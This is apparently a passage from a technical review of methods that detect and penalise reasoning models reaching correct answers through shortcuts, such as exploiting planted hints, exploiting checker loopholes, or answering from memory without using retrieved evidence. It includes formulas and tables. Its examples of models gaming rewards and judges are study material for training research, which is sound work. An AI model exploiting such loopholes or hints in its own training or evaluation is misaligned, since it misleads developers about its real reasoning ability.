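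This explains why pairwise training should rank steps better, but the false-positive rate also depends on where the scores fall relative to a fixed threshold, so a PRM can lower it by scoring more strictly. In a similar run with 12,000 pairs, the share of correct steps that the PRM rejected rose from 4.27 to 7.10 per cent. The full version of PRISM lowered the false-positive rate much further, to 47.13 per cent, and rejected 12.69 per cent of correct steps. Stricter scoring isn't the whole explanation, because Agrawal and colleagues find that PRISM offers a better trade-off than the original PRM across different thresholds.

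PRISM rejects 12.69 per cent of correct steps, and the chance of at least one false rejection grows with the number of steps in a response. If a developer flags every response with a rejected step, and errors on different steps are independent, the original PRM would flag 35 per cent of sound ten-step responses and PRISM would flag 74 per cent. Errors probably cluster in some responses, so the real figures would be lower. Even so, a PRM that is useful for comparing steps may be a poor detector of flawed responses.

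Agrawal and colleagues consider rejected sound steps the lesser problem. They analyse a system that samples many responses and picks one that the reward model accepts. If a proportion p of responses is correct and the reward model accepts a proportion α of the others, the chance of picking a correct one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of samples grows, provided the model accepts every correct response. With p at 0.5 and α at 0.2, more sampling never raises this chance above 83 per cent. Wrongly rejecting correct responses only means that the system needs more samples. But this argument doesn't carry over to penalties. A system that selects responses can ignore a sound derivation it has rejected, whereas a training method that penalises the derivation makes the model less likely to produce it again.

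### Judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons

A judge can itself learn shortcuts if its training rewards only its verdicts. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that compares two responses. It lists their differences, turns the important ones into criteria, evaluates both responses and names a winner. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate examples, then applied reinforcement learning. In one version, they rewarded the model only when it chose the preferred response.

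The judge was tested on comparisons from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and its stated reasons were checked against a reference list. The final row of the table shows the paper's own method, RightDiff, which also rewards the reasons.

| Training of the judge | Correct verdicts | Reference reasons found | Correct verdicts on other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
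| Then rewarded for verdicts | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then RightDiff | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the verdicts raised accuracy slightly, but the judge found fewer of the right reasons and reached about twice as many correct verdicts for other reasons. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a judge, fell from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent.

RightDiff multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the reference reasons, so a wrong verdict gets no reward, however good its reasons. Chen and colleagues limit how many reasons count and allow each to match only one reference reason. Without the first limit, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per comparison instead of 3.3.

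Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference reasons for the HelpSteer3 test, so "right" means agreement with that model on cases where human annotators had agreed about the winner. The task was also to compare responses in general, not to detect shortcuts. The result still matters for judges of reasoning, because a judge trained only to label responses as sound or unsound could learn to rely on length or polish.

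### Removing what the shortcut needs

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, define a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes while a hint or loophole is present but fails once they remove it. The definition does not depend on whether the steps are valid, although they expect the reasoning to look plausible.

They create explicit hints by beginning the prompt with "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by the correct answer. For implicit hints in mathematics, they use the answer as the question's index number and train the model with GRPO until it exploits the pattern. To test a response, they ask the same question without the hint, which requires generating a second complete response and yields a simple label.

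They also study a loophole in the checker, which accepts any multiple of 5 as well as the correct answer. In this case, they keep the response and apply the correct check to it. Responses that exploit this loophole have wrong answers, so they are not shortcut successes.

The test can mislabel a response by chance. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a question by sound reasoning 60 per cent of the time. A single new attempt without the hint will fail 40 per cent of the time, and the test will then mislabel a sound success as a shortcut. More attempts would reduce the error but require more compute. The developer also has to know what to remove. If the model memorised the answer in earlier training, the prompt contains no hint to remove, although isomorphic perturbation testing can expose some such shortcuts by renaming the objects in a task.

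In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) test whether a search agent's answer relies on the evidence it retrieved. They delete the retrieved passages just before the final answer, keep the question, the search queries and the agent's own reasoning, and have the model write the answer again. If the answer changes, they count the original as relying on the evidence. In a separate test, they ask the model the question without any search to find out whether it needed to search.

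The test keeps the agent's reasoning, which may already contain the crucial fact, copied from a retrieved page. The answer would then survive even though it came from that page. Cheng and colleagues checked variants of the test, including one that also deleted the reasoning, and these agreed with the standard version in 93 to 96 per cent of cases.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original was ungrounded, either. A model may already know the year of a treaty and also find a page that states it, so deleting the page leaves the answer unchanged even though the page supported it. An answer may also change because the gap in the text confuses the model, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, or because the model phrases the same answer differently. Even when the test correctly detects that an answer depended on the retrieved text, the model may have misread that text.

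### Estimating the result from inside the model

Zhang and colleagues avoid the second response by looking at when the model settles on an answer. Their detector, ConfLens, stops the written reasoning after each step and inserts the marker that normally precedes the final answer. It then measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are for the next token:

C = Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the probability of token i. This is negative entropy, so C is close to zero when one token is almost certain and far below zero when many are possible. ConfLens plots C over the course of the reasoning and takes the area under the curve. A response gets a high score if the model was already confident near the start, which Zhang and colleagues call premature answer commitment.

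Yu and colleagues' CIR also cuts the reasoning short, but it tracks the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. ConfLens measures confidence in any answer, so a model that is sure of a wrong answer at first and then corrects itself through careful reasoning can look as though it took a shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues compared ConfLens with a GPT-4o judge and with TRACE, an earlier method that samples several answers after each cut. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where 1 means the detector flagged every shortcut and nothing else.

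| Task | GPT-4o judge | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Seconds per query, mathematics | 0.18 | 3.82 | 0.35 |

ConfLens performs about as well as TRACE on implicit hints in mathematics and is about eleven times faster. Its advantage over the judge is largest for implicit hints, whose influence is hard to see in the text, and almost disappears for explicit hints in code. The judge was at a disadvantage because the prompt Zhang and colleagues print for it contains the response but not the question.

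Asking the model to predict whether its partial reasoning would lead to a correct answer worked less well. It was usually less confident on shortcut responses than on faithful ones, the opposite of what its token probabilities indicated.

These results come from favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the threshold for flagging a response, and they kept only challenging questions for the mathematics task. On an easy question, a model may be confident from the start because it can solve the problem in one step, and ConfLens could wrongly flag this as a shortcut. ConfLens also uses only the first token of the answer. Many code answers might begin with the same bracket, so confidence in that token would be weak evidence that the model had settled on the rest. All methods did worse on code, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to longer answers. Shortcuts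 were also harder to detect early in training, before the model relied on them fully, although a penalty might be most useful then.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their detector, ConfLens, could help models that score written responses. They used two Skywork reward models, which learn from preferences. Among the responses these models accepted, the share with correct answers exceeded the share that were faithful by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in code. When ConfLens flagged a response, the researchers added a sentence warning that it probably did not reflect how the model that wrote it had reached its decision. The reward models then accepted a larger share of faithful responses. A plain warning worked better than one that stated a probability.

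Search-G1 replaces both of its interventions with estimates that Cheng and colleagues call readouts. Each readout is a small classifier whose input is the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network at a given point in the text. One uses the state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model could answer without searching, and the other uses the state at the end of the answer to predict whether deleting the evidence would change it. They train both readouts on the results of real interventions on 300 separate questions.

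The evidence readout accurately distinguished answers that depended on the evidence from answers that did not. For a 3-billion-parameter model, its AUC was 0.959 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and 0.871 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts. AUC is the probability that the readout scores a random evidence-dependent answer above a random independent one, so chance is 0.5.

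Over 25 training updates, testing every response by deleting the evidence would require up to 16,000 extra answers, one for each sampled response. The readouts require at most 1,800 extra answers for training, and each response must also be run once through a saved copy of the model.

Readouts also go out of date as the model changes. Cheng and colleagues compared readouts they left unchanged with ones they retrained regularly. After 150 updates of the smaller model on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the evidence readout had an AUC of 0.589 when left unchanged and 0.878 when retrained. For the readout that predicts whether search is necessary, the AUCs were 0.482 and 0.786. The team therefore planned to retrain both readouts every 25 updates.

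Search-G1 uses the readouts to give bonuses for correct answers. An answer found by searching gets a bonus if the model needed to search and its answer relied on the evidence, and a direct answer gets one if the model's own knowledge was sufficient. Repeated searching lowers the reward by 0.02, so every correct answer still gets a much higher reward than a wrong one.

The smaller model gave an exactly matching answer 45.3 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 35.2 per cent for Search-R1, a method that rewards correct answers with a fixed bonus for not searching. It also made 2.1 searches per question instead of 3.3. On 600 questions that human annotators checked, 36.0 per cent of its answers were correct and supported. A model trained with GPT-5 as the judge reached 35.5 per cent, so the readouts did about as well without calling a judge during training.

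### How judge errors add up

Any of these signals will flag some sound responses, and the share of flagged responses that are sound depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose 30 per cent of correct responses are shortcuts, and a judge catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 correct responses, it flags 240 of the 300 shortcuts and 70 of the 700 sound responses, so about 23 per cent of the 310 flagged responses are sound.

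In general, if s is the share of correct responses that are shortcuts, c the share of shortcuts that the judge catches and f the share of sound responses that it wrongly flags, then

sound share of flagged responses = (1 − s)f / ((1 − s)f + sc).

The table keeps the same judge and makes shortcuts rarer.

| Shortcuts among 1,000 correct responses | Shortcuts flagged | Sound responses flagged | Sound share of flagged |
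|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 23% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 93% |

Once shortcuts make up less than about 11 per cent of correct responses, most of the responses this judge flags are sound. A penalty that works therefore becomes less accurate as training goes on, because it reduces the number of shortcuts. The same problem arises on easy questions, where flawed successes tend to be rarer. A more cautious judge might catch only half of the shortcuts but wrongly flag only 1 per cent of sound responses. At 50 shortcuts per 1,000 correct responses, 28 per cent of the responses it flagged would be sound, instead of 70 per cent.

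The judge's errors also distort measurements of progress. If the true share of shortcuts fell from 30 to 5 per cent, the share flagged by the original judge would fall only from 31 to 13.5 per cent. A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true share, but cannot tell which responses the judge mislabelled.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops a correction of this kind for checkers of final answers. Applied to the judge in the example, it would give a reward of 1.14 to each response that passes and −0.29 to each one that is flagged. The average reward would then be 1 for sound responses and 0 for shortcuts, but each of the 70 sound responses that the judge wrongly flagged would still receive −0.29. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected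 values directly as weights in the update.

The calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on all kinds of responses. Cai and colleagues note that real checkers violate this assumption, and cite evidence that a stock opening phrase can lead language models to accept wrong answers. The penalties mostly add noise if a judge flags sound responses at random, but if it tends to flag terse ones, the penalties train the model to write longer responses.

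### Valid reasoning that did no work, and untidy reasoning that did

Even a judge that never misreads a response can disagree with an intervention, because the judge assesses the written reasoning while the intervention tests whether the answer depends on the hint. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, all 93 students in a class take mathematics, a foreign language or both. Seventy take mathematics and 54 take a language, and the problem is to find how many take only mathematics. With an implicit hint present, the model calculates that 70 + 54 − 93 = 31 students take both, so 70 − 31 = 39 take only mathematics. Every step is valid. Without the hint, the model derives 39 again but then gives 28 as a more typical answer.

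Zhang and colleagues class the response with the hint as a shortcut because the model no longer succeeded when the hint was removed. It is still a grounded success, like the recalled answer 24 with a flawless derivation. The response needs no penalty if the aim is reasoning that a user can check. It does indicate a problem if the model is meant to answer correctly without hints, but penalising it would also make the valid derivation less likely.

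The opposite case is a correct answer that rests on untidy but real reasoning. To count the divisors of 360, a model might list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 18, then remove the 7, double the remaining twelve and answer 24. It never explains that each remaining number pairs with a larger divisor, or why the list stops at 18. A judge that demands complete reasoning might flag this response, and a judge applying Ding and colleagues' definition strictly would, because including 7 was a mistake. Yet the model got the answer from the list, and cutting the response off before the list would probably leave the model unsure of the answer.

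PRISM could make this kind of error more common. To create more wrong steps for training, Agrawal and colleagues move a later step of a solution to an earlier point and label it wrong, even if it is mathematically true. This trains the process reward model to reject steps that come too soon, but a capable model may skip steps because it doesn't need to write them down.

A developer could penalise only responses that fail both a reading of the text and an intervention. This would avoid penalising the untidy count and the derivation of 39, but it would miss any memorised answer with a flawless justification.

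## Lowering the reward of a flawed correct response

The simplest way to penalise a correct response that a judge has flagged as flawed is to subtract from its reward. Ding and colleagues do this in Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO) and leave the rest of the training unchanged. A lower reward doesn't necessarily make the response less likely, because training still reinforces it, though less strongly, if the reward remains above the group's average.

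### A small judge trained to locate errors

Ding and colleagues had used Qwen3-32B to measure how common flaws were, but it was too slow to check every response during training. Smaller models were faster but flagged too many sound responses. On a test set of responses with correct answers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9 per cent of the flawed ones, but only 69.4 per cent of the responses it flagged were flawed.

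They therefore trained this small model to judge better. They used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to generate responses to DAPO questions, and kept the responses with correct answers. They then ran Qwen3-32B three times on each response to find the first error, and discarded any response for which the three results differed. This left about 85,000 examples.

The small model learned from these examples by reinforcement learning. It earned +1 for labelling a response correctly and −1 for labelling it wrongly. When it correctly flagged a flawed response, it also lost

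|predicted position of the first error − true position| / number of steps.

If a ten-step response first goes wrong at step 4 and the judge points to step 7, the judge earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Without this deduction, a judge choosing between two labels could often earn the full reward by guessing. RightDiff addresses the same problem for judges that compare responses.

After training, 87.5 per cent of the responses that the judge flagged were flawed, and it caught 91.4 per cent of all flawed responses. Qwen3-32B, which had supplied the training labels, scored 85.1 and 90.8 per cent on the same measures. Ding and colleagues also got a better reasoning model from FAPO when they used the trained judge than when they used the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

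### When a lower reward becomes a push downwards

FAPO gives a sound response a reward of 1, a wrong response −1 and a flawed correct response 1 − λ, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Let α be the share of the group that is sound and β the share that is wrong. The remaining share, γ = 1 − α − β, is flawed, and the average reward is

μ = α − β + γ(1 − λ).

A flawed response has a negative advantage when its reward is below this average, so when 1 − λ < μ. Collecting the terms in 1 − λ on one side, and using 1 − γ = α + β, gives

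(1 − λ)(α + β) < α − β,

which rearranges to

α/β > 2/λ − 1.

The appendix to FAPO contains the same condition. The main text calls α the share of "positive samples", but the condition holds only if that means sound responses. The number of flawed responses doesn't affect the condition, because adding more of them moves the average towards their reward but never past it.

With FAPO's default of λ = 1, training makes flawed responses less likely only if the group contains more sound responses than wrong ones. The group of eight responses to the divisor question has three sound, three flawed and two wrong, so the ratio of sound to wrong is 1.5. The table shows their advantages for different penalties.

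| λ | Reward of a flawed response | Ratio of sound to wrong must exceed | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no ratio is enough | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | +0.96 | +0.11 | −1.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| 4/3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | +1.22 | −0.41 | −1.22 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

At λ = 2/3, the reward of a flawed correct response falls by a third of the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, and training still makes the response slightly more likely. At λ = 1, training makes it less likely, but the push is only about a ninth as strong as the push on a wrong answer.

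When a group contains only two kinds of response, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Suppose all eight answers are correct, five by sound reasoning and three by shortcuts. The model learns nothing from this group in ordinary training, whereas FAPO gives the sound responses an advantage of +0.77 and the flawed ones −1.29, however small λ is. This restores pressure towards sound reasoning on questions that the model always answers correctly. It also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, because a sound response wrongly flagged in an otherwise sound group gets −2.65.

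FAPO changes nothing on very hard questions when the only correct response is a lucky guess. With seven other responses in the group, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 for any λ below 2, as in ordinary training. The default penalty therefore doesn't reduce the largest advantages that lucky guesses can receive.

Ding and colleagues also argue that training becomes gentler once the ratio of sound to wrong responses passes 4/λ − 1. Above that ratio, the penalty increases the standard deviation of the rewards, and they conclude that the advantages of sound and flawed responses become smaller. This doesn't follow, because the penalty also lowers the average reward. For example, with λ = 1 and six sound responses, three flawed and one wrong, the penalty raises the advantage of a sound response from 0.33 to 0.75 and changes that of a flawed one from 0.33 to −0.75. Only the wrong response's advantage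 moves closer to zero, from −3.00 to −2.24.

### What FAPO achieved

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO questions, with eight responses per question, and compared each with a model trained the same way but without the penalty. The table gives results for the larger model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. Qwen3-32B judged which correct responses were flawed.

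| Test | Score without penalty | Score with FAPO | Flawed share without penalty | Flawed share with FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The average score across six tests rose from 51.0 to 54.8. Scores on programming problems rose from 28.6 to 33.6, one of the largest gains, although the training questions were all mathematical.

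The reduction in flaws is harder to assess, because Qwen3-32B both measured it and labelled the data for the judge used in training. A model could look sounder than it was if it had learned to write what Qwen3-32B accepts. Ding and colleagues therefore read 20 correct responses from each model on each test themselves. They found flaws in 15 of the 60 responses from the ordinary model and 9 of the 60 from the FAPO model. This also suggests that FAPO reduces flaws, but a difference of six responses could easily be chance. Both checks found the most flaws on GPQA-Diamond, where a guess has a good chance of being right, and FAPO did little to reduce them there.

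FAPO also made responses shorter late in training. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model relying less on self-correction, which they regard as a kind of flaw once the model can solve a problem directly. The judge writes about 3,000 tokens for each response it assesses, more than the 7-billion-parameter model wrote in answering. They kept the extra training time below 20 per cent by running the judge alongside the rest of training.

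Their most instructive ablation used a finer reward, based on the proportion of steps before the first error. The model then wrote only the steps it was most confident about. Its scores improved at first and then stalled, and its reasoning developed more of the unexplained jumps that the reward was supposed to remove. A single deduction for a flawed response gives the model less to exploit, although skipping a doubtful step could help it avoid that deduction too.

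### Do flawed successes help at first?

Ding and colleagues chose λ = 1 because they describe flawed successes as stepping stones in learning. In their account, rewarding a model for right answers before it can solve a problem properly speeds up early progress, but once it can, the same reward keeps it using unreliable reasoning. With λ = 1, training switches from encouraging flawed successes to discouraging them when sound responses start to outnumber wrong ones, so the switch needs no preset schedule.

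GRPO calculates advantages within each group, so the change happens separately for each question. Sound responses may outnumber wrong ones from the first step on an easy question, but may never do so on a hard one. FAPO's schedule therefore depends on the question's difficulty as much as on the stage of training.

The best evidence that rewarding flawed correct responses helps early in training comes from the trial in which Ding and colleagues scored them as wrong (λ = 2). Accuracy rose more slowly at first than in ordinary training but ended up higher. Rewarding these responses may therefore speed up early learning, but the model reached a higher final accuracy without it.

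The paper's comparison of penalties also raises a doubt about the theory. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 without a penalty, 34.6 with λ = 2/3, 36.8 with λ = 1 and 39.6 with λ = 4/3. (The paper's table labels two of these runs λ = 1/3 and −1/3, but those are the rewards for a flawed response, and the paper's formula gives λ = 2/3 and 4/3.) The earlier the penalty took effect, the better the model did. The comparison doesn't include λ = 2, so it can't show whether any early encouragement of flawed correct responses is worth keeping.

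The case for later harm is stronger, since every penalty tested improved on ordinary training. But the gain may not come entirely from discouraging shortcuts. The judge learned from Qwen3-32B, a newer model than either of those being trained, so its verdicts contain information that a check of the final answer doesn't.

### Scoring flawed responses as wrong

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, apply the strictest penalty by giving a response with the right answer but faulty reasoning a correctness score of 0, the same as a wrong answer. They train Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge. The judge receives a complete reference solution instead of just the final answer. It checks whether the response's reasoning agrees with its conclusion, and then whether the reasoning is logical and fits the image.

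In one example, a model is asked how many horses are in a picture. It correctly answers four, but it misses a pale pony on the left and counts a nonexistent pink horse behind a fence.

To test what the reference solution contributes, Lu and colleagues collected about 30,000 responses that reached the right answer but were rejected by both their judge and a much larger model. People checked 1,000 of them and agreed that 95.8 per cent contained errors. The table shows how many of these responses each judge rejected with different kinds of reference.

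| Judge | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 50.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.6% | 82.1% |

Giving the judges the final answer barely helped, which makes sense because every response already had the right answer. Giving them the full solution helped far more and almost removed the larger judge's advantage. However, the test favours the smaller judge with the full solution, because the responses came from those it had already rejected under that condition. On a second reading, it apparently accepted 18 per cent of them. The test also contains no sound responses, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100 per cent.

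The model wrote about 230,000 responses in one pass through the training data. Lu and colleagues confidently identified 20,600 of them, or 8.9 per cent, as having correct answers but faulty reasoning. These made up roughly 15 per cent of the responses with correct answers.

Scoring flawed responses as wrong causes a problem on hard questions. If a group contains flawed and wrong responses but no sound one, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing. FAPO would reinforce the flawed responses in such a group. ContextRL instead has the judge write a report on the mistakes in each failed attempt, and the model tries again with the report in view. Responses that now pass, and that don't mention the report or the earlier attempt, join the original group as if the model had written them without help. Lu and colleagues scale down the advantages in these mixed groups. The second attempt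 supplied sound responses for 8.56 per cent of questions. These responses are better to learn from than lucky guesses, because their reasoning has passed the usual check.

ContextRL averaged 62.4 on reasoning tests and 65.2 on perception tests, compared with 58.2 and 64.3 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the second attempt lowered the average over eight tests from 66.7 to 65.1. Replacing the full solution with the final answer in the judge's prompt lowered it to 64.7, but this weaker judge was still asked to check the reasoning, so the ablation measures the value of a better judge, not of having a penalty.

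In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues tested the harm done by flawed responses more directly by training the model to imitate 50,000 responses, of which between zero and 30 per cent were flawed. At 30 per cent, scores on two tests of mathematical reasoning were 1.6 and 1.8 points lower than with sound responses alone, while the score on a test with high-resolution images hardly changed. The result suggests that flawed responses modestly harm reasoning, although imitation differs from reinforcement learning.

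### Why search agents can become more accurate without better evidence

A program can check parts of a search agent's response separately, so a developer can adjust the credit for searching and for answering. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count an answer as supported if the correct answer appears in at least one passage the agent retrieved. This check needs no judge, but a passage can contain the right words without supporting the answer.

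A 3-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1, which rewards the final answer, became more accurate on all seven sets of questions used to test it. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require several facts, the model gave 25 correct answers before training and had retrieved support for 21 of them. After training, it gave 35 correct answers but had retrieved support for only 15. The share of correct answers with support also fell on one other set, from 88.3 to 71.8 per cent. It rose on the remaining five, so this training can reduce that share but does not always do so.

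Liu and colleagues explain how it can happen with a short calculation. Suppose a proportion p of the n responses in a group retrieved the answer. Let Δ be the accuracy of those responses minus the accuracy of the others, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the advantages of the responses with evidence add up to

n p(1 − p)Δ / σ.

Suppose four responses in a group of eight found the evidence, and three of those four answered correctly. If two of the other four answered correctly from memory, Δ is 0.25 and the responses with evidence have a total advantage of about +1.03. If three answered correctly from memory, the total is zero. If all four did, the total is about −1.51, and training discourages the responses that found the evidence.

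This is the same algebra as in Wen and colleagues' proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning, with retrieved evidence in place of sound reasoning. But assuming that responses with evidence succeed more often is much less safe than assuming it of responses with sound reasoning, because a model may remember the answer without retrieving anything, or find the right page and misread it.

### Correcting the credit without changing its sign

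Grounded Credit Assignment leaves the rewards unchanged and adjusts the advantages afterwards. It divides each response into three parts: the searches up to the first one that returned the answer, any other searches, and the final answer. The table shows the largest adjustment to each part, as a percentage of the size of the original advantage. A plus sign marks an increase, which makes a negative advantage less negative.

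| Outcome | Searches up to the first success | Other searches | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, answer correct | +5% | −1% | +10% |
| Evidence found, answer wrong | +5% | −2% | −10% |
| No evidence found, answer correct | none | −2% | −1% |

Within each part, upward adjustments are largest for tokens that the model chose with low confidence, and downward adjustments are largest for those it chose with high confidence. If the model found no evidence and gave a wrong answer, the response keeps its original advantage. If the document collection doesn't contain the answer, a correct answer from memory is legitimate, so Liu and colleagues leave that response out of the update.

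No adjustment exceeds 10 per cent of the original advantage, so none can change its sign. An unsupported correct answer with an advantage of +0.58 keeps at least +0.57, while a supported one can rise to about +0.64. Training therefore reinforces both, but the supported one slightly more. If every response in a group is correct, all the advantages and adjustments are zero, so the method has no effect on the groups where FAPO's effect is strongest.

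The results are surprisingly large for such small changes:

| Model and method | Exactly matching answers | Responses that found the answer | Supported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Search-R1 | 37.4% | 45.8% | 76.9% |
| 3 billion parameters, with the correction | 43.1% | 64.7% | 93.4% |
| 30 billion parameters, Search-R1 | 46.3% | 65.1% | 92.3% |
| 30 billion parameters, with the correction | 52.6% | 71.9% | 94.1% |

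The smaller model improved mainly because it found the evidence more often. Once it had found the evidence, it answered correctly about 66 per cent of the time under either method. The penalty on unsupported answers probably contributed little, because it removes at most 1 per cent of the credit for the answer and such responses were only 2 to 3 per cent of those sampled in training. The extra credit for useful searches is a more plausible cause, although Liu and colleagues didn't test each adjustment separately. When they stopped distinguishing useful searches from the others, the smaller model's score fell to 40.3 per cent and the supported share to 82.0 per cent.

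The tests of larger and smaller adjustments also show how noisy the scores are. Under the formula, halving the coefficients for all the parts has the same effect as halving the overall scale, yet one version scored 41.2 and the other 43.7. The gain of 5.7 points over Search-R1 is larger than this difference, but the tests can't establish the best size for the adjustment.

Liu and colleagues warn against removing the limit because training collapsed in a run without it. The model's choice of words became close to random after about 145 steps. But they traced the collapse to a much larger penalty on wrong answers given after the model had found the evidence, so the run doesn't show that training would collapse if unsupported correct answers received negative advantages.

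In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead add to the reward for search agents. Their agent sees what it can recall about a query alongside the search results, and declares which source it is using. It earns extra reward if its answer matches that source, so an answer from memory can earn the full reward if the agent declares memory as the source. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, fabricated evidence appeared in about 4 per cent of responses, compared with 16 per cent under Search-R1.

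Whether a penalty should reverse the sign of an advantage depends partly on what the developer wants to happen to a shortcut when the model has nothing better. Grounded Credit Assignment keeps reinforcing the shortcut and favours a supported answer only by a small difference in credit. FAPO with λ = 1 makes the shortcut less likely as soon as sound responses outnumber wrong ones, and in the group of eight the gap between the two kinds of correct response is 1.28 instead of about 0.06. The smaller correction suits a crude detector. Word matching can't establish whether a passage supports a "yes" or "no" answer, for example, and about 3 per cent of the training questions have such answers. A mistake there removes at most 2 per cent of a sound response's credit, whereas in FAPO the same mistake can teach the model to avoid the response.

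## Ranking correct responses against one another

FAPO's judge labels each correct response as flawed or sound, and every response it flags loses the same amount of reward. A judge that is slightly too strict flags many sound responses, and one that is slightly too lenient misses many shortcuts. A judge that compares responses doesn't need a threshold for what counts as flawed. For the divisor question, it only has to rank the derivation of 24 above the invented rule. The result is a within-positive ranking, which orders only the correct responses in a group by the quality of their reasoning.

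Language models also seem to be better at comparing outputs than at scoring them. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) found that language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing two outcomes than when scoring them separately, although the outcomes came from simulated control tasks, not written reasoning. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model to score text responses and another to write an assessment and name the better of two responses. The second was much better at ranking, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used its probability of preferring a response as the reward. They attribute this partly to the written assessment, which often leaves those probabilities poorly calibrated.

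Counting how many other responses each one beat raised the trained model's score on MATH-500 from 44.8 to 45.6 with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and from 41.2 to 46.4 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Training used open-ended requests and ranked every response, so the result supports comparing responses in general rather than comparing only correct ones.

Comparing all pairs of six correct responses takes 15 comparisons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a scheme that takes 10, by picking one response at random and comparing each of the others with it in both orders. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A judge that ranks all the correct responses in a single call avoids cycles but needs a longer input.

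### From tiers to rewards

For their Groupwise Ranking Reward, Jia and colleagues give only the correct responses to a judge, along with the question and the reference answer. The judge sorts the responses into tiers in a single reading, best first. It is told to place responses in the same tier if they are equally correct and reason in much the same way.

Suppose K responses are correct. For each one, let b be the number of correct responses in lower tiers and c the number of others in its own tier. Its raw score is

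s = (b + c/2) / (K − 1).

This is the response's win rate against the other correct responses, with a tie counting as half a win. Jia and colleagues then subtract the average raw score and add the result to the correctness reward:

correct response: R = 1 + λ(s − average s)

wrong response: R = 0.

They set λ to 1. If only one response is correct, it keeps a reward of 1.

The average raw score is always 1/2, because the two responses in each pair share one point however the judge orders them. Rewards for correct responses therefore lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and average exactly 1, so the ranking only moves reward from some correct responses to others.

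In the group of eight, suppose the judge puts the three grounded successes in the top tier and the three shortcuts below them. Each grounded success beats three responses and ties with two, so its raw score is (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8. Each shortcut beats none and ties with two, which gives 0.2. The rewards are 1.3 for grounded successes, 0.7 for shortcuts and 0 for wrong answers. The group's mean is still 0.75, so training now makes the shortcuts slightly less likely. The table also shows the case where the judge puts every response in its own tier, with all the grounded ones first.

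| Responses | Advantage, no ranking | Reward, two tiers | Advantage, two tiers | Rewards, strict ranking | Advantages, strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | +0.58 | 1.3 | +1.09 | 1.5, 1.3, 1.1 | +1.43, +1.05, +0.67 |
| Shortcut | +0.58 | 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | +0.29, −0.10, −0.48 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1.49 | 0 | −1.43 |

With λ = 1, a correct response's reward is s + 1/2, and the group's mean is p, the share of its responses that are correct. Training therefore makes a correct response less likely only if

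s < p − 1/2.

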